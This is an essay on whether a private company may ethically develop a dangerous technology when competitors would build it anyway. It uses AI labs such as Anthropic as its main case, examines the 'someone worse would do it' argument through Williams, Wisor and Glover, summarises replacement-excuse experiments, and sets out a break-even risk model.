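# Whether a private company facing competitors can ethically develop a dangerous technology

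## The question and the terms it needs

Private companies develop much of the world's new technology, and some of it can seriously hurt people who never bought it. Sometimes a company sees the danger in its own field and expects competitors to go ahead whatever it does. It can then stay out of the field, build the technology in a way that does less harm, or build it while campaigning for rules that would bind every company. Philosophers, economists and people inside such companies disagree about which of these choices are acceptable, and about whether the presence of competitors should change the answer.

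Companies in oil, medicine, weapons, cars, chemicals and biotechnology have all faced some form of this choice. In 2026 much of the argument concerns artificial intelligence (AI), and in particular Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, describes AI as possibly one of the "most world-altering and potentially dangerous technologies in human history". It explains Anthropic's decision to build AI anyway as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders. This reasoning depends heavily on whether powerful AI would arrive without Anthropic.

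In practice a company can combine the options. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes its approach as a "middle way" between not building AI and building it recklessly fast. He also calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, for companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and for talks with authoritarian governments. Elsewhere he lists earlier campaigns, including ones for transparency laws and for export controls on chips. Anthropic has not entirely abandoned the option of staying out either. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. In that case, the company wrote, such AI must not be built, and Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm.

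### Four questions

People who argue about such a company tend to conflate four questions: whether it may enter the field, whether it may continue once it has entered, how it must behave while it continues, and whether its presence makes the outcome better or worse.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A company sells a gas that farmers use to kill pests in stored grain, and some of the gas drifts into nearby houses. The company was the first to sell the gas, and once it had shown that the gas was profitable, rivals began selling cheaper canisters that leak more. Farmers now buy 100 tonnes a year, 40 from the company and 60 from the rivals. The company's gas injures one neighbour for every five tonnes sold, and the rivals' gas injures one for every two. The company's gas therefore injures 8 people a year and the rivals' gas injures 30, for a total of 38. If the company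 shut down and the rivals took over all its customers, the total would rise to 50.

On these figures, the company probably should never have entered the market, because its entry started the trade and made the outcome worse than if it had never started. But it has a decent case for continuing, because leaving now would mean 12 more injuries a year. Neither conclusion settles how it must behave. It may owe the neighbours a warning and a better seal on the canister, and it can fail to provide either while still being the least harmful seller in the market.

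Amodei's account of Anthropic's founding in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) touches on all four questions. He recalls asking himself whether to work on AI at all, and concluding that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build it, so that "how" mattered as well as "whether". He adds that a careful company could lower the total risk compared with a world without it, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. The step from how AI is built to whether a company should build it needs the most support. If many organisations are going to build a technology, it matters a great deal that they build it carefully, but it does not follow that another organisation should build it too.

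Whether a person can ethically work for such a company is a separate question from whether the company itself acts ethically. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished the two when he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he judged the company's expected effect on the world to be positive, though with less confidence than he would have liked. He also said that his decision did not depend on that judgement, because a person can do right by working on safety inside an organisation that does harm on balance. If his argument succeeds, it excuses the employee, but the company's conduct still needs a separate defence.

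### What the terms mean

A dangerous technology is one that may seriously harm people who did not make it, buy it or agree to the risk. Many hazardous products don't meet this definition. For example, a faulty parachute kills someone who chose to jump. Cars do meet it, because a fault can also injure people outside the car. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars.

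Economists call such a harm a negative externality, meaning that it falls on someone outside the sale. Buyers can punish a careless company by going elsewhere, but bystanders can't, because they buy nothing from it. Askell and her co-authors, all three then at OpenAI, therefore expect companies to spend too little on protecting bystanders unless regulation or liability makes them bear the cost. Lawsuits also deter companies less as the possible disaster grows, because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

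A competitor is any organisation that could supply the technology, or a close substitute, soon enough to affect the outcome. It can be a state as well as a company; one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a halt is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A competitor can also be an organisation that is not yet in the market, since an outsider can buy the business of a company that quits.

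The baseline is what would happen if the company stayed out or stopped. Much of the disagreement over Anthropic is about baselines. Carlsmith compares today's AI industry with the same industry without Anthropic, and prefers the first. But removing Anthropic from today's industry leaves its rivals as they are after years of competing with it. The essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* starts from an earlier point, with a critic's charge that the researchers who went on to lead the company had significantly sped up AI development from the beginning. Some of this history is undisputed. Anthropic itself says that members of its founding team developed "scaling laws" in 2019, which showed that larger models trained on more data improve predictably, and that the team led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. It is unclear how soon somebody else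 would have done the same. The critic's baseline is much like Carlsmith's if it would have taken a few months, but very different if it would have taken several years.

Restraint means declining, delaying or limiting the development or sale of something that a company could profitably provide, so dropping a product nobody wanted does not count. Askell and colleagues give the example of a company that refuses to build a lucrative face-recognition system because it could undermine civil liberties. Safer design means building and selling the technology in a form that does less harm. Their example is a self-driving car with a cap on its speed. Both choices can cost the company money, but restraint leaves customers whom a rival may pick up, while a safer design gives those customers another version to buy and gives rivals something to copy.

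Askell and colleagues count an AI system as responsibly developed if most people would find its risks tolerable, given how severe the harm could be, and would also accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. To meet this standard, a company must be willing to delay a release, or to abandon a project that fails a high bar of safety. The standard doesn't depend on what competitors do, so the most careful company in a reckless industry may still fall short of it.

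### What changes when the developer is private

A private company differs from a public body in ways that matter when deciding whether to develop a dangerous technology. Governments have developed such technologies too, and being elected does not make a government careful.

A private company has no public mandate to develop a dangerous technology. When an elected government exposes people to a risk, they can vote it out, and legislatures and courts have some control over it in the meantime. The neighbours of a private laboratory have no such control over its board unless the law provides it. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, presses this point against Amodei's plan for slowing AI down. He objects mainly to who gets to make the plan, and asks whether the AI industry should be permitted to regulate itself at all. Amodei grants part of this when he writes that society must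 have a say in how people use the technology. Carlsmith goes further. He puts the probability that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk". This is compatible with his judgement that Anthropic does more good than harm, because a company can do good overall without having the authority to take such a risk.

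Private companies also have owners who expect a return. Anthropic says commercial success is central to its mission because revenue pays for research on the most capable models and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. This may be true, but a company that put money ahead of its mission would say the same. In September 2026 Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft registration document, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. Carlsmith points out that employees who hold shares also stand to lose money when the company chooses safety over sales, and could lose a lot if it dropped out of the race. He decided to accept shares anyway, at least for now. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, his reading notes on the company's 2023 statement, objects that the statement never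 discusses the incentives of founders, funders or staff, all of whom would have strong reasons to speed up.

It is harder to say how far such pressure has already changed Anthropic's behaviour. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that companies under pressure to race end up cutting corners. His statement about the past is some evidence, since a departing critic has little reason to flatter his old employer, though one person sees only part of a large company. Askell and colleagues model companies as pure profit-seekers to study a bad case. They do not believe the model is accurate, and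 they warn that treating companies this way can help to make it accurate.

A private company is usually free to stop developing a technology. Unlike a soldier under orders or a public agency with a statutory duty, it ordinarily has no legal obligation to develop a new product. Competition can make stopping very expensive, and investors may resist it. Even so, a company that says it had no choice generally means that it didn't want to accept the consequences of stopping. Those consequences matter morally, especially to employees who would lose their jobs, and the company should weigh them, but they don't force it to continue.

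### Judging by results and judging by the act

A consequentialist judges acts by their results. In the gas company's case, she adds up the injuries under each option and prefers the option with the fewest, after counting whatever good the gas does for farmers. If leaving means 50 injuries and staying means 38, she would say the company should stay unless another option does better. She must look for such options, because the same money and staff might prevent more injuries by lobbying for a legal limit on leaks. She must also count indirect effects, such as new rivals whom the company's profits attract. Carlsmith reasons partly in this way when he weighs the useful things that Anthropic is unusually likely to do against its part in worsening the race and bringing dangerous systems forward.

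A deontologist holds that some acts are wrong whatever the results, and starts with what the company itself does and to whom. Its gas injures eight people a year who never agreed to the risk. The company can reply that its rivals would have injured 20 people in serving the same customers. But the eight may answer that they still have a complaint against the company for what it did to them, even if others would have done worse. On this view, the rivals bear the main responsibility for what they do after the company leaves. Many deontologists still allow a prohibition to be broken when enough lives are at stake, but they disagree about how many. They also disagree about whether exposing someone to a small risk is the same kind of wrong as injuring them.

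Both approaches would condemn the company if it could cheaply stop the leaks and chose not to. They disagree when an act that looks wrong in itself seems to prevent something worse. A company claims to be in this situation when it says that someone less careful would otherwise do it. Each approach has a weakness here. The consequentialist needs estimates of what rivals would do, and those estimates often come from people who will profit if the company proceeds. The deontologist's refusal can leave more people injured, and he has to explain to them why the company was right to step aside.

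### Why the answer depends on rivals

A small change to the example reverses the consequentialist's advice. Suppose the company leaves and its rivals pick up only 10 of its 40 tonnes, because the other farmers go back to older methods that harm nobody. Rivals then sell 70 tonnes and injure 35 people, three fewer than before. The company's gas is as clean as before, and the company is still the most careful in the trade, but its presence now does net harm. Staying and leaving cause equal harm if rivals pick up 16 tonnes, or 40 per cent of the company's sales. A company that doesn't know whether rivals would pick up more or less than that doesn't know whether it is helping. A deontologist who allows exceptions for very high stakes also needs some idea of what rivals would do, to judge whether leaving would lead to disaster.

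Rivals can do more than replace a company's lost sales. Askell and colleagues describe what can happen when one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster. Its chance of finishing first rises and everyone else's falls, so the others have a reason to cut as well. If they all do, they end up roughly where they started, but with more dangerous products. Amodei expects pressure in the opposite direction, with rivals copying a more responsible company's good practices to avoid losing recruits and customers to it, although he concedes that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Matuschak found no discussion in Anthropic's 2023 statement of whether other AI companies would pay attention to its safety work, or why they should.

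Neither pattern always holds. Askell and her co-authors assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledge research suggesting that latecomers often do better. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made safety failures expensive for established industries. A company's refusal could therefore accomplish a lot in one industry and nothing in another, even if both refusals were equally sincere.

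Past cases help show how rivals responded under particular conditions, but not how they would have responded if the company had decided differently. Judging that requires other evidence, such as the plans rivals had already made and the factories or staff they had ready when the company made its decision.

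## The argument that someone worse would do it instead

Companies and governments often defend a harmful trade by pointing to whoever would take it over. According to the economists Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 both argued that Britain could stop its arms industry from operating, but that somebody else would then supply the weapons. The worse-actor argument adds that the replacement would do more damage. Written out in steps, it runs as follows:

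1. What I propose to do would normally be wrong.
2. If I don't do it, a rival will.
3. The results would be much worse if the rival did it.
4. If I do it, the rival can't.
5. So I may do it, and if the difference is large enough, I must.

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion follows only if preventing someone else's worse act can justify a bad act of one's own.

### George the chemist

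Bernard Williams attacked that assumption in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He describes George, who has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, young children and few job prospects. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and wants to refuse. The colleague replies that the job will then go to a chemist without scruples, who will probably push the research along faster.

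A utilitarian, meaning a consequentialist who counts only people's welfare, would tell George to take the job, because his family would gain and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams doubted that this was the right answer and was sure that it was not obviously right. George has built his life partly around commitments like his opposition to these weapons. If he must drop them whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce more welfare, his actions no longer come from what he cares about most. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity. He also thought that each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions that we don't have for other people's.

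Williams thought other considerations could sometimes outweigh integrity. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen prisoners from execution by shooting a twentieth himself, and Williams thought Jim probably should.

The philosopher Scott Wisor, who wrote about the subject at length in 2014, finds Williams's idea of integrity too narrow. George is also a father, and he presumably cares how many people the weapons kill. Wisor doesn't see why anyone should call George a model of integrity if he protects one commitment while his family suffers and a worse weapon appears. This is a reasonable point about George, but it doesn't fully answer Williams, who was objecting to the idea that a person should weigh his deepest commitments against everything else.

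Williams's objection is harder to apply to a company, which has no life to build around a commitment and whose owners can change its purpose. Wisor thinks that institutions can still have integrity, and he judges it by their record. An oil company may have integrity if it reluctantly stays in one or two countries with terrible governments, but not if it signs contracts with many such governments and claims each time that some unnamed competitor would be worse.

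George's position is also closer to Carlsmith's than to that of Anthropic's founders, because the laboratory already exists and his decision affects only who fills one job there.

### What has to be true

Wisor calls George's situation the "moral problem of worse actors" and defines it strictly. Agent A has at least average morals, and agent B has below-average morals. Other things being equal, A ought not to do the act, but B intends to do it if A doesn't, with much worse consequences. A can easily and reliably foresee both B's intention and how much worse the consequences would be. Only one of them can do the act at any given time.

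His invented Captain Responsible meets every condition. He receives an order to raid a village, but he believes the order is a mistake because the village poses no grave threat. If he leads the raid, a handful of people will die. If he refuses, Captain Reckless will lead it and hundreds will die. The raid needs only one commander, so he keeps Reckless out of it by taking command.

Wisor's definition excludes several similar situations. It doesn't cover a rival who would do exactly as much harm, or slightly less. It doesn't cover harms that add up, as when many dealers sell arms into the same war and each sale arms more people. He also excludes cases where any one of many actors could do all the damage. If hundreds of companies are thinking of dumping toxic waste in a river, and one load is enough to spoil it, no company can save the river by dumping first.

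These exclusions rule out much of ordinary business. A company that enters an open market may simply add a competitor, since the market has room for more than one seller. Not all of Wisor's own examples fit his definition well. One is American arms sales to governments that abuse human rights, but he also uses arms sales to illustrate harms that add up. He concedes that this is the weakest of his four examples, though his reason is that sellers may have little influence over their customers. An oil concession fits better, because a stake such as the one Talisman sold in Sudan has one owner at a time.

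This argument assumes that only one party can act. That assumption fails for Anthropic's founders, because training their own large models could not stop OpenAI from training them too. To defend their entry, they need a different claim, such as that a careful company changes how its rivals behave, and they need separate evidence for it.

### Two extreme cases

Wisor uses two counterexamples to argue that neither the act nor its results can settle the matter alone. The first challenges deontologists who give no weight to what others will do. Suppose George refuses the job, and his replacement develops a new chemical weapon that kills many hundreds of millions of people. If George could easily have foreseen this, Wisor thinks it counts heavily against a moral theory if it implies that the deaths were irrelevant to his decision.

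Wisor answers the consequentialist with the case of a commander ordered to attack unarmed, innocent villagers. If the commander leads the attack, 1,000 people will die. If he refuses, his second in command will lead it, the same 1,000 will die, and one other person will suffer a broken finger. A consequentialist, who looks only at results, has to say that the commander is morally obliged to lead the massacre. Wisor considers this absurd enough to refute the view. For readers who think a broken finger is too trivial to count, he replaces it with one additional death.

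The change makes the example more serious but less decisive. A consequentialist can point out that the additional victim is a real person with as much to lose as anyone else. She can also say our horror at the commander comes from experience of real wars, in which nobody knows the two death tolls in advance and an officer who refuses an atrocity may encourage others to refuse. But neither reply removes the discomfort of saying that the commander would be wrong to refuse.

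Wisor takes a middle position, giving weight both to the reasons against an act and to the results of leaving it to somebody worse. As the gap in results grows, a normally forbidden act becomes permissible, and with a large enough gap it may become obligatory. Even then he calls it "morally objectionable". He contrasts this with self-defence, where the attacker has lost the protection that normally makes violence wrong. Captain Responsible's victims have not lost that protection, so the captain still owes them something, including compensation. Wisor makes an exception for the most terrible acts, which may become permissible, but which no serious morality can require a decent person to commit.

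The position lacks a threshold. Wisor acknowledges that he has not worked out how much worse the rival's results must be, or how to decide a particular case. His counterexamples don't help locate the threshold because they fall far to either side of it. Most people who accept the middle position would probably let Captain Responsible cause five deaths to prevent 300. They might divide evenly over causing five deaths to prevent eight, and the theory would give them no way to settle who was right.

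If AI could kill billions, it matters who builds it. A company that believes this may therefore seem to be close to the case of George and the hundreds of millions, but it would also be endangering those lives itself. All of the risk it creates counts against going ahead, and the only reason in favour is the amount by which that risk is lower than its rival's.

### Whether the rival would really do it

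Companies can't be certain what their competitors will do. Wisor doesn't think this makes the argument worthless, since we are uncertain about the consequences of nearly everything we do. He proposes giving the argument less weight when the rival is less likely to act, and when the rival's results would differ less from the company's.

The gas company's break-even point of 40 per cent is one case of a general rule. Let *h* be the harm if the company acts, *H* the harm if the rival acts, and *p* the probability that the rival acts if the company refuses. Assume that nobody suffers harm if neither acts, and that the company would keep the rival out by acting. The expected harm is then *p* × *H* if the company refuses and *h* if it goes ahead. Going ahead does less expected harm only if *p* is greater than *h*/*H*.

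A company that is only slightly less harmful than its rival needs to be very confident that the rival would develop the technology if it did not. If the rival would do ten times as much harm as the company, a probability just over 10 per cent is enough. The threshold rises to 50 per cent if the rival would do twice as much harm, and to about 83 per cent if it would do only a fifth more. Anyone who also gives weight to the wrongness of the act itself will want a higher probability in each case.

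Wisor gives an example in which the United States considers ending its support for an abusive government, but sees a 40 per cent chance that another backer will step in and let promising peace talks collapse. He would still give that risk some weight, because the collapse could mean decades of war. This is sensible, but it loosens his own definition, which required that the first party could easily and reliably foresee what the second would do.

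The forecast can also be wrong. Wisor recalls that opponents of abolishing the British slave trade warned that other nations would expand theirs. William Pitt, the prime minister, replied that the French were busy with a rebellion in Saint-Domingue, their colony in what is now Haiti, and that the other slave-trading countries lacked the capital. He then asked whether anyone could ever end such an evil if every nation waited for all the others to agree.

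The number of possible replacements also matters. If only one other person is good enough to advance the research, George might talk that person out of taking the job, but he is unlikely to dissuade dozens of equally good applicants. Wisor thinks campaigners against apartheid were better placed to discourage replacements in the 1980s because they could reach a large share of the countries and companies that might do business in South Africa. He expects this to be much harder today because investment can come from so many places.

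Self-interest can distort the forecast as well, since George needs a salary and a company needs revenue. The belief that refusing is pointless is also comforting. Ziegler and colleagues cite an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in which almost a third of participants paid to make it less clear that a morally questionable outcome depended on them.

### Whether the rival would be worse, and whether there are other options

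The claim that a rival is less careful needs its own evidence. In AI, that rival is often China. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that the leading companies' present course is morally impermissible. He also considers the appeal to China overused, because he thinks Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a foreign rival would willingly accept a higher risk of extinction. It is a weaker answer to the worry that a rival might be sloppier, or might use a safe and powerful system to oppress people. A company that relies on the worse-actor argument should specify which of these dangers it means, because being more careful about one doesn't make it more careful about the others.

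The argument also tends to leave out alternatives. Captain Responsible could send word ahead to the villagers, organise other soldiers against the order, or arrest his second in command. Wisor replies that some choices are binary, such as whether an oil company provides revenue to a genocidal government. But he accepts that a company can stay or leave in better and worse ways. A company that leaves can choose its buyer on human-rights grounds, condemn the government publicly and press for sanctions.

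His reply is correct, but it doesn't justify staying if the company has compared a well-planned way of staying with a poorly planned way of leaving. Like the gas company, it has to count what its money could achieve if spent on lobbying instead, although it can fairly add that some of that money would not exist without the business.

Accepting the argument also gives companies a reason to want worse rivals. An arms exporter could excuse its own sales by encouraging less scrupulous sellers to enter the market. Wisor doubts this is a serious danger, because exporters already make the excuse whether or not philosophers approve. He also expects the duties he attaches to the argument, such as working for regulation, to make the problem rarer over time. That depends on companies accepting the duties along with the permission to sell, but it is the permission that makes them money. Even a company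 that never recruits a worse rival gains by describing its existing rivals as reckless. Wisor says that if his approach made decent people used to doing terrible things, nobody should promote it.

### When the replacement would be no worse

People often use a weaker argument, in which the rival doesn't have to be worse. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. The paper is partly about people who say their own contribution to a harm is too small to matter.

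Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village as a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The bandits begin to worry about the morality of this, so the following week each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he has made no perceptible difference to anybody, even though the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

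Glover answers that where harm comes in degrees, a person causes a share of it even if nobody could detect that share. If it takes a hundred similar acts to produce a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. On this principle, a company can't excuse a small leak into a badly polluted river by pointing out that the leak has no detectable effect on the fish.

Glover's bean example doesn't fully answer the argument that someone else would do it instead. A bandit who stays at home saves each villager a bean only if no other bandit takes his place. Glover also considered indirect effects, since one person who joins in may encourage others, and one who refuses may discourage them. When these effects are too small to matter, the remaining reason to refuse is a principle he found in Alexander Solzhenitsyn: lies may enter the world and even rule it, but not with my help. Glover was wary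 of this principle because people can care more about keeping their own hands clean than about anyone else's welfare.

Business people have another version of the argument, which is that everyone is doing it. Ronald Green, in *When Is "Everyone's Doing It" a Moral Justification?* (1991), gave it limited support. He discussed conduct that is common in business but less than ideal, where competitors' behaviour forces hard choices on managers. He did not think such conduct becomes acceptable merely because it is common, and he proposed five conditions for deciding when a manager may follow the others. He called these conditions prima facie, meaning that weightier reasons can still override them.

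A manager who defends a practice by saying that everyone does it is usually worried that behaving better than the rest would hurt her own company, such as through lost sales or jobs. The worse-actor argument concerns outsiders, who would supposedly suffer more if she refused. The two arguments are easy to confuse, and a company may say that it must keep developing the technology for the public's sake when its real fear is losing money by stopping.

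### What people do when someone else could take their place

Economists have tested how readily people act on this reasoning. Ziegler and colleagues set up markets of five buyers and five sellers in which each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. The early trades earned the buyer and seller more than the vaccines cost, but later ones left them as little as €0.20 to share. In some markets each person could trade only one unit, so anyone who abstained reduced the number of trades that could take place. In others each person could trade up to three, which allowed other traders to make the trades that an abstainer declined.

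In the single-unit markets, 16 per cent of participants tried to make trades that earned them tiny sums and did comparatively large harm, as did 32 per cent in the three-unit markets and 83 per cent in the unrestricted market. Trading in the unrestricted market was statistically indistinguishable from what purely selfish people would have done.

The unrestricted market changed what participants did far more than what they thought was right. When Ziegler and colleagues asked 1,022 people about taking €1 for oneself in place of a €1.50 donation, 841 rated it socially inappropriate. Participants also judged trading to be about equally inappropriate in all the markets.

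A few unscrupulous traders could in principle have produced this result by themselves. To check, the economists formed groups only of people with middling moral preferences and told them so, but this protected the vaccines no better. They also showed some traders figures from an earlier session in which many people had kept trading, and others figures from a session in which few had. Those led to expect more trading by others traded more themselves.

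The traders' forecasts were partly self-fulfilling. A trader who expected others to make the trade was usually right, but many of those others were trading because they expected the same. In an earlier version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues also reported that people left these markets too pessimistic about their fellow traders' morals. A company that has watched its competitors race may likewise overestimate how willing they would be to do harm if they were not racing.

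Bartling and Özdemir, who call this excuse the "replacement excuse", report in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023) that people did not use it when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but were more inclined to use it when no such norm existed. This is hard to reconcile with the vaccine markets, where most people recognised a norm and broke it. Competitive pressure in the market may explain the difference.

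*Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) addresses this disagreement with a survey experiment on 2,414 people in Germany. Participants chose between a cheaper product with higher carbon emissions and a more expensive one with lower emissions, such as an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train. Some participants also read that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take the seat. The researchers paid out on a random selection of the choices, in cash or as a donation to a climate charity.

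In Danzer and Holzmann's preliminary results, the excuse led to more high-emission choices, especially for travel and clothing. It also made people think selfish choices were more common and changed how acceptable they thought others would find those choices. This suggests a norm may not restrain the excuse for long, because people who hear the excuse often enough may change their idea of what the norm is. Danzer and Holzmann point out that the excuse is easy to debunk, since lower demand would eventually mean fewer flights.

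In all these experiments, the replacement would have done the same harm as the person who stepped aside, so they tested a weaker argument than the one AI companies use. Even so, most people in the unrestricted market acted as if it were good enough. Executives who sincerely believe that their rivals are worse have a stronger reason to go ahead, and far more money at stake than the small sums in the experiments. The results are a good reason not to treat an executive's confidence as evidence that rivals are worse, though they don't show that such executives are wrong.

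### A chain of worse actors

AI companies have repeatedly used this argument about one another. In Häggström's summary of the history, DeepMind, which now belongs to Google, began with the aim of creating superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) for the benefit of humanity. The founders of OpenAI had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind. Distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic, and later of Elon Musk's company xAI.

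He takes this history from *The Compendium* (2024), by Connor Leahy and other critics of the race to build superintelligence, and the motives it gives the founders are the critics' interpretation. Amodei's own account of founding Anthropic, for instance, emphasizes how people build AI. But if that interpretation is even roughly right, four companies now exist partly because each set of founders thought the technology would be safer in their hands.

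The founders may all have been sincere, and some may have been right about the company they distrusted, but they can't all have been the most careful. An outsider can't tell from the argument alone which of them was right, because a reckless founder who believed in his own judgement would make the same argument. None of the earlier companies closed when a new one opened, so each founding added another developer for the next group of worried researchers to distrust.

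Häggström lists several explanations for the race, including the belief that someone else will do it and the belief within a company that it must get there before the others. As an illustration, he quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, saying in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". Häggström insists that an explanation is not automatically an excuse. In his view, a company that reasons this way while following its commercial incentives resembles a player who always defects in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

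A defender of Anthropic can reply that its founders did not start the competition and could not have ended it by staying out. That may well be true, but the founders of xAI could have used the same argument to justify competing with Anthropic. Researchers who came to distrust Anthropic could start another company for the same reason, and Anthropic's leaders would struggle to explain why the argument justified only their own.

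## Whether a careful newcomer lowers the total risk

Anthropic's founders added a company to the race while OpenAI stayed in it, so they reduced the danger only if adding a careful competitor made the whole race safer. That depends on how often the newcomer does work that a worse company would otherwise have done, and on how much its arrival speeds up the other companies.

### Filling a job and joining a race

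The effect of replacement is easiest to work out for a single job. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the example of a graduate, Sophie, who would save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If she turns the job down, the charity will hire someone slightly less efficient, who will save nine. So by taking the job she saves one extra life a week, not ten.

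The same reasoning applies to harmful jobs. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company so that she can give away much of her salary. Somebody else would have taken the job otherwise, so on MacAskill's account she makes the climate worse only if she causes more emissions than that person would have. He also discusses Oskar Schindler, who made mess kits and ammunition for the Nazis, used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Schindler's inefficiency did good because nobody else could run those factories while he had them. An AI company that works slowly doesn't stop its rivals from working faster.

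MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote that replacement can be much more complicated than this. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd 2012) examines one complication. Todd calls the comparison between a person and her immediate replacement the Simple Analysis, and argues that it stops too early because one replacement leads to another. His Sophisticated Analysis counts the effects at every step. If George, the chemist in Williams's example, kept an unscrupulous rival out of one weapons laboratory, the rival might join another, and George would then achieve much less than his older colleague promised.

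Each time a new company hires an engineer from a competitor, the competitor looks for a replacement, perhaps at a university or an ordinary software company, so the field probably gains a person. Chips may be different, because if the chip factories are already at full capacity, every chip the newcomer buys is, for a while, one fewer for its rivals. The newcomer's funding may or may not add to the field's total, since some of its investors would otherwise have backed a rival and others would have bought property.

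Displacement is how much of the newcomer's work replaces its rivals' work instead of adding to it. Speed-up is how much the newcomer's arrival accelerates the whole field. A newcomer can cause a lot of both. For example, it might win half of a rival's customers, which scares the rival into releasing its next product early.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows how these effects combine. Suppose that one AI system will be decisive, so that the risk of catastrophe depends on who builds it and how. Let *R* be the risk if the careful company stays out. If the company enters, it has a probability *s* of building the decisive system itself, and the risk in that case is *r*. Its entry also speeds up the field, which adds *a* to the risk whoever wins. Finally, its example and its lobbying may make its rivals more careful, which takes *g* off the risk when a rival wins. The total risk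 with entry is then:

*s*(*r* + *a*) + (1 − *s*)(*R* + *a* − *g*)

Entry makes no difference when this equals *R*, which happens when:

*a* = *s*(*R* − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*g*

The right-hand side is the most speed-up that the company can cause without raising the total risk. Its first term is the benefit from displacement, and its second is the benefit from influence.

A commenter on an online forum posed a hypothetical in which someone at Anthropic puts the risk at 15 per cent if Anthropic builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) and 30 per cent if another company does. These percentages are neither measurements nor anyone's published forecast. They serve here only as an illustration, as do the values of *s* and *g* below.

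| Chance that the company builds the decisive system | Risk if it does | Fall in rivals' risk through its influence | Speed-up at which entry breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | none | 3.75 points |
| 25% | 15% | 2 points | 5.25 points |
| 25% | 25% | none | 1.25 points |
| 25% | 25% | 2 points | 2.75 points |
| 10% | 15% | none | 1.5 points |
| 10% | 15% | 2 points | 3.3 points |

In the first row, the company is half as dangerous as its rivals, but its entry does net harm if it adds more than 3.75 points to everyone's risk. A rival still wins three times out of four, and the company's caution doesn't help in those cases. If entry adds 5 points, the total risk rises from 30 per cent to 31.25 per cent, even though the newcomer is by far the safest company.

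The third row shows the result if the company has been too optimistic about itself. At 25 per cent it is still safer than its rivals, but its margin is two-thirds smaller than it thought. This matters because the company supplies much of the evidence about *r*, and its founders would probably not have started it if they thought they were only slightly more careful than everyone else.

Influence over rivals becomes more important as the company's chance of winning falls. With a 25 per cent chance, lowering the rivals' risk by 5 points would reduce the total risk as much as the company's whole advantage in safety does. Influence can also be harmful. A safety-minded company tends to recruit safety-minded people, some of whom had been arguing for caution at its rivals. If their departure raises the rivals' risk by 2 points, the break-even figure in the first row drops from 3.75 points to 2.25.

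Suppose each extra year of preparation would lower the risk by 3 points, because researchers would understand the systems better and governments would have passed some laws. The entry of the company in the first row would then do net harm only if it brought the decisive system forward by more than 15 months. Someone who thinks delay achieves little, perhaps because safety researchers learn mainly from the newest systems, would estimate a smaller increase in risk for each month lost.

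### What the calculation leaves out

The model treats all the rivals as one. Suppose there are two, equally likely to win, with risks of 20 and 40 per cent, so that the average is still 30. Before counting any speed-up, total risk falls by 6.25 points if the newcomer takes its 25 per cent chance of winning entirely from the more dangerous rival, but by only 1.25 points if it takes that chance entirely from the safer one. A careful newcomer may well compete most directly with the safer rival, since both want the same staff and appeal to the same cautious customers.

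A more serious problem is the assumption that only one system matters. If the careful company builds a dangerous system and a rival later builds another, the world runs both risks. On the forum figures, the chance of a catastrophe from at least one system is about 40 per cent if the risks are independent, compared with 30 per cent from the rival's system alone. Building first helps only if it reduces the risk from the rival's system, for instance because the careful company's system helps people defend themselves against it, or because governments base their rules on the company's methods.

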